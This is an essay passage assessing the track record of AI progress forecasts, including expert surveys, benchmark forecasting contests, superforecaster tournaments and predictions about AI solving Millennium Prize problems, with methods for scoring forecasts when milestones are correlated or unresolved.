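Two weeks after announcing his change of mind, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he writes that they mainly disagree about how likely it is that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, will produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the probability at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

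The difference comes mostly from one assumption. Erdil doubts that AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that it could. In the conversation, he gives this a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are close to fully automating their research, and that progress will then probably speed up a great deal.

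Patel's date of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 don't conflict in the way that the ranges in Carlini's quiz did, because full automation presumably includes physical work, which AI could still be unable to do after it has overtaken human experts at intellectual work. Erdil's 20% also means that an 80% interval for expert-beating AI, with 10% on each side, would have to begin before 2029. If such AI arrives at the end of 2028, his interval will contain it. If his probability were instead at the lower end of the 10–20% he gives in conversation, the interval might not contain it, so a few percentage points decide whether the forecast counts as a miss.

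Short summaries make disagreements between forecasters look sharper. Patel introduces Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence next year, but Kokotajlo says AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that this might happen in 2028 or 2029. A reader who sees only the introduction could accuse him of being more confident than he has said he is.

What happens by the end of 2028 won't settle whether Kokotajlo's or Erdil's view is right. If we take Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as 50%, an explosion by then would be 2.5 times as likely on his view as on Erdil's, and the absence of one would be 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view as on his. Someone who started out undecided between them would then give Kokotajlo's view a 71% probability if the explosion happened, or Erdil's a 62% probability if it didn't.

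## How AI forecasts have compared with what happened

It is too early to check most forecasts about advanced AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's weaknesses. But several sets of shorter-range forecasts can now be compared with what happened. For forecasts about a year ahead, there is a count of how often people's ranges contained the right answer.

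### Scoring forecasts when some milestones are still open

Suppose a forecaster gave dates for ten milestones in 2020, and three of them have arrived by the end of 2026. Comparing only those three arrival dates with her forecasts would be misleading, because milestones that arrive this soon will tend to be earlier than she forecast. Some of the other seven may arrive decades late, but nobody can measure how late until they do.

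A fairer method counts every milestone, whether or not it has arrived. It adds up the probabilities the forecaster gave to each milestone arriving by now and compares the total with the number reached. If she gave each of ten milestones a 20% chance, the expected number of arrivals is two. If the milestones are independent, the chance of six or more is only about 0.6%, so six arrivals would be strong evidence against her forecasts.

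AI milestones aren't independent, though, because they all depend on the same pace of progress. If they were perfectly correlated, either all ten would arrive or none would, and the chance of six or more would be 20%. If the correlation between any two milestones were 0.5, the chance would be about 16% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated events, so six arrivals would be only mildly surprising.

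A simple formula shows how much information is lost. If each pair of n milestones has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty milestones correlated at 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because at that correlation any number of milestones provides no more information than two independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI milestones, but even at 0.1, thirty provide less information than eight independent ones.

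Separating the milestones a forecaster expected by now from those she expected later helps distinguish overprecision from location error. Suppose she gave ten milestones an 80% chance of arriving by now and another ten a 20% chance, so she expected eight from the first group and two from the second. If all of the first group and six of the second have arrived, her forecasts were too late in both groups. If five of each have arrived, her dates were too early for some milestones and too late for others, and she was too sure both that the first group would arrive by now and that the second would not.

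### ESPAI's first forecasts, ten years on

The first ESPAI round took place in May and June 2016, so the period covered by its ten-year forecasts ended in mid-2026. Grace and colleagues received answers from 352 researchers and asked a random group of at least 24 of them about each of 32 narrow milestones. The pooled forecasts gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

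From that alone, the expected number of arrivals could be anywhere between 10 and 26. It would be 10 if those 20 milestones each had a 50% chance and the other 12 had almost none, and 26 if the 20 were nearly certain and the other 12 were each just below 50%. A proper score requires the ten-year probability for each milestone, which the survey's probability questions asked for. Deciding which milestones have arrived is harder than calculating how many were expected.

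| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 round | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, which is a lower standard |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop worker | 2022 | Respondents in 2023 still placed it in the future |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2024 | ChatGPT could arguably do this in late 2022 |
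| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT could arguably do this in late 2022 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Almost certainly feasible by autumn 2026, given the research results below |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which ones to prove | 2059 | AI was helping to solve famous open problems by autumn 2026, but ones people had posed |

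The mathematics forecasts look wrong by decades if judged only by their 50% dates. The 2016 forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 45 years, about as long as the forecast for publishable theorems, and gave a 10% chance within nine years. If the curve for theorems had the same shape, it gave about a 12% chance of arrival by late 2026. The same reasoning gives about 15% for the Putnam competition. Both events were unlikely, but not extremely so, and AI progress in mathematics would bring both forward together. Many individual researchers were probably more surprised than these figures suggest, because the pooled forecast spreads its probability over a wider range of dates than most people's own forecasts.

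The survey's wording makes it hard to determine when a task became feasible. ESPAI respondents forecast when a leading laboratory could do a task, which may be before anyone has done it. In 2016, respondents gave superhuman play at the mobile game Angry Birds a 50% chance within three years, and the task was still on the survey's list in 2023. The lack of a demonstration doesn't show that the forecast was wrong if no laboratory has thought the task worth the effort.

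The later rounds also kept every 2016 task, whether or not the survey team thought AI could already do it. In 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, respondents therefore forecast when AI would write simple Python code and good school essays. Even if they had all thought AI could already do a task, the published date would have been after the survey, because the fitted curves start at zero on the survey day.

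This makes it hard to learn much from changes between survey rounds. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Some of these tasks probably took longer than expected. But a median date also moves later whenever time passes without AI achieving the task, and for tasks that AI could already do, the later date is not evidence of a delay.

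### Benchmarks that rose faster than forecast

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, avoid most of this trouble because they produce a score on a known day. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best AI score on each benchmark at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

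The largest surprise came from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also faster than expected on recognising actions in videos, but slower on classifying images altered to fool the model.

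The platform may have caused some of this apparent overconfidence, because it limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, said that without the limit there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result, but he was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95% quantile. Steinhardt had paid a separate forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a MATH forecast with no limit on its width. The 50.3% that AI reached in 2022 was around the 75% quantile of that group's forecast for *2026*.

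Luck also contributed to the miss, since Google's result of 50.3% appeared on the day the question closed. A delay of one day would have made the forecast look much better. But forecasters had reason to allow for a large jump. One reader commented on Steinhardt's post that the best score on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had looked up such cases could have kept the central forecast at 12.7% and still given a score of 50% a more than negligible chance.

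Some of the same people did better in the second year. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, after the surprise. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that when the questions closed in June 2023, the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but gave almost no probability to the actual MMLU result, even though the same thing had happened a year before.

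Two good results are little evidence of calibration, but Steinhardt also wrote down his reasons in advance, and these can be checked too. He correctly expected larger models to drive most of the progress on MMLU. For MATH, he named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that future models would also train on more data. So his ranges were wide enough to allow for at least one oversight.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

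Forecasts for two or three years ahead err more clearly in one direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest among 169 superforecasters and subject experts, held from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to what AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

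| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes happened. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to about 0.4 expected outcomes out of four, and the experts' to about one. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four was about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But three of the four concern mathematics or exams, and the same models improved on all three. However strongly the outcomes are correlated, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

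These figures also give a rough idea of whether the forecasts were too narrow. If they are the chances each group gave to AI doing at least this well, an outcome given less than 10% falls above that group's 80% interval. Three of the four outcomes were inside the experts' intervals, and the Olympiad result was just outside. With only four questions, that is consistent with intervals of about the right width. But all four outcomes were in the upper half of the experts' distributions, which suggests that they expected somewhat slower progress. For the superforecasters, three of the four outcomes were outside. Either their forecasts were centred much too low or they were also too narrow, and four questions are too few to tell which.

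Steinhardt found signs of narrow tails among the experts as well. The 2024 results weren't in yet in 2023, so he used Metaculus forecasts, which had an extra year of information. Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the 2024 MATH score would be above the experts' 95% quantile, and a 30% chance for MMLU. A 95% quantile should leave only a 5% chance. For the superforecasters' 95% quantiles, the chances were 25% and 50%. Steinhardt's own median for MATH was almost the same as the experts', but he had put his 95% quantile at a score of 97.5% instead of 95%, which reduced the chance of a higher score to 7%.

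The tournament's climate questions suggest that the experts' advantage on AI may not have come from better general judgement. The experts also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate on that subject. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than an algorithm that continued the current trend, although taking the median of participants' forecasts made them much more accurate.

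### How often the ranges for 2025 were right

The closest thing to a laboratory test of overprecision comes from a survey about AI progress in 2025. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. As well as a central forecast, they could give an 80% interval for each of seven quantities. The results are in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

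| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened or soon after | Median forecast | Outcome | Hit rate of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
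| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the stated 80%. For the five benchmarks alone, the figure was 81%. In laboratory studies, 80% intervals often contain the outcome only 40% to 60% of the time, so these forecasters did much better. The median forecast was too low for Cybench and revenue but too high for SWE-bench and public concern.

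However, the 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes in a single year. If those outcomes are correlated at 0.5, they give less information than two independent outcomes would. If AI progress had been much faster or slower in 2025, most of the hit rates could have fallen together. Giving an interval was optional, and only about a third of those who answered each question gave a valid one. These people may have thought harder about their uncertainty than the rest. Epoch AI also changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the hit rate for that benchmark may be based on the earlier figure.

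The nearly perfect median forecast for FrontierMath is partly a coincidence. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement predicted too little progress and those who answered afterwards predicted slightly too much, so the two errors roughly cancelled.

Revenue forecasts had the lowest hit rate. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents expected would have produced at most $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. A range based on past growth rates doesn't allow for growth speeding up.

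The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Those forecasts implied 1.55 increases on average, and all three ratings rose. If the three were independent, the forecasts gave that outcome a 12% chance, so it is weak evidence of bad forecasting. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so that forecast couldn't be checked.

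Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Good ranges for next year's benchmarks therefore don't show whose ranges for HLMI to trust. The AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't yet add evidence on this, because the year isn't over.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In August and September 2025, the expert panel LEAP forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced these prizes in 2000, offering a million dollars for each of seven famous mathematics problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

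LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers of 277 experts. The last column shows the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP. These forecasts come from Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| AI solves or substantially assists by | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
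| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 30% or less and another quarter 81% or more. Some of the optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and its partners were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. One pessimist cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of them.

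In September 2026, a year after the survey, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

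Judged by the date of the proof, the median forecasts were too late. They gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, so both solutions came before the start of an 80% interval with 10% on each side. The chance by the time of the OpenAI solution was perhaps 5%. The result is still consistent with the 60% chance by 2040, since an event in 2026 also counts as happening by 2040. The evidence counts most against the experts who thought an arrival before 2040 unlikely. The top tenth of experts gave it a 95% chance, more than nine times the 10% given by the bottom tenth.

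Under the question's wording, however, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. Reynolds reports that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years' wait after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a solution first published in late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because he noticed this rule. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

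LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. If the answer for 2027 is no, the median expert's 10% scores 0.01, and Mayland, who read the rules most carefully, gets the best score, 0.0004 for a forecast of 2%. If the question had been about a correct proof, which is probably what most readers have in mind, the answer would have been yes. The median expert would then have scored 0.81 and Mayland 0.96, one of the worst scores.

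The panel also had difficulty applying the rules consistently. According to LEAP, many low forecasters mentioned the two-year wait, but the published medians combine their answers with those of people who may have been thinking of the proof itself. "Substantially assist" was also open to interpretation, since it means that five specialist mathematicians would agree that AI's part of the solution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. The Riemann proof should meet this standard easily, since Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. But the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, and its president told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

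ESPAI's definition of feasibility would give yet another date, autumn 2025. If OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, a leading laboratory that started in autumn 2025 could presumably have solved it within a year, so the milestone was already feasible then. Depending on the definition, the milestone was therefore reached in 2025, in 2026, or no earlier than 2028. In ESPAI's 2023 round, solving such a problem was one of the few tasks that respondents thought more likely than not to take over ten years, but by ESPAI's definition it took about two.

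Other forecasts varied as widely as LEAP's. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), forecasters' median date was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people took part, and to count, a solution had to come from an AI system working independently and be published in a peer-reviewed journal. A larger Metaculus crowd gave AI almost no chance of solving one of the problems before July 2025, and AI solved none by then.

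In autumn 2026, forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved were still too late. Some forecasters expected it to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that forecasters still said 2035 a week before the proof was announced.

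It is unfair to judge a forecaster by what she said the week before the event. Someone who puts the median nine years away gives roughly a 0.15% chance to any particular week in the near future. If she repeats her forecast every week, the last one before the event will look terrible however good her forecasting is. It's fairer to choose a date in advance, such as the start of the year, and ask what probability she gave then to a proof by the end of 2026. After 6 October, she should also have taken account of OpenAI's announcement that day that it had solved an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis.

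### Forecasts that expected too much

Choosing cases after the outcome is known weakens the whole comparison, because forecasts that expected too much progress are easy to overlook. The Riemann proof gets attention because it was a surprise, while a robot that still can't fold laundry as fast as a shop worker rarely makes headlines.

The oldest AI forecasts concern human-level AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. For a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts.

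This record makes forecasters look far too optimistic, but milestones that haven't been reached skew it in the opposite direction from the three early arrivals at the start of this section. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so every prediction of it that has come due was too early, and no prediction can be counted as too late until it arrives. Simon gave a single date, so we can tell that his prediction was too early but not how sure he was. The 2016 ESPAI forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. Those nine years have passed without it, which had a 90% chance of happening if the forecast was right.

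Driving and household robots provide more recent examples. Robots were forecast to fold laundry by 2022, and later rounds of ESPAI gave later dates for truck driving. LEAP's question about driverless taxis could produce another miss. Murphy and colleagues told panellists that such cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, according to Reynolds. People were then taking about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, so that share would be roughly seven million driverless trips a week, 28 times what the driverless taxi company Waymo was providing in April 2025. Mayland forecast 2.2% because he expected city-by-city regulation and car manufacturing to slow the rollout.

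These misses suggest that forecasters misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI. They probably didn't just underestimate the overall pace of progress, because then robots and driverless lorries should also have arrived earlier than forecast, as the mathematics did. Mayland mentions a well-known reason, Moravec's paradox: tasks that are hard for people, such as complicated calculation, may be easy for computers, while tasks that people do without thinking, such as moving objects around, may be hard.

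Whether this kind of mistake counts as overprecision depends on how much probability people gave it. Wider ranges should cover errors that run in opposite directions on different tasks. In 2016, a researcher could have expected AI to do mathematical research decades after folding laundry, and still given the research a 15% chance of coming within ten years. Another with the same median date might have given it a 0.1% chance, and only that second researcher would have been badly overconfident. The number of researchers like the second can be found from their original answers but not from the pooled curve.

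Errors have been more one-sided within each kind of task. Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were too low for nearly every language and mathematics benchmark, even among people who had practised forecasting for years. Most of the error seems to have come from central estimates that were too low across forecasters, and some from overprecision, with too little probability given to extreme results. By 2025, after several years of such surprises, a self-selected group of forecasters gave one-year ranges of about the right width. They may have learned from the earlier misses, or progress in 2025 may just have been close to what they expected.
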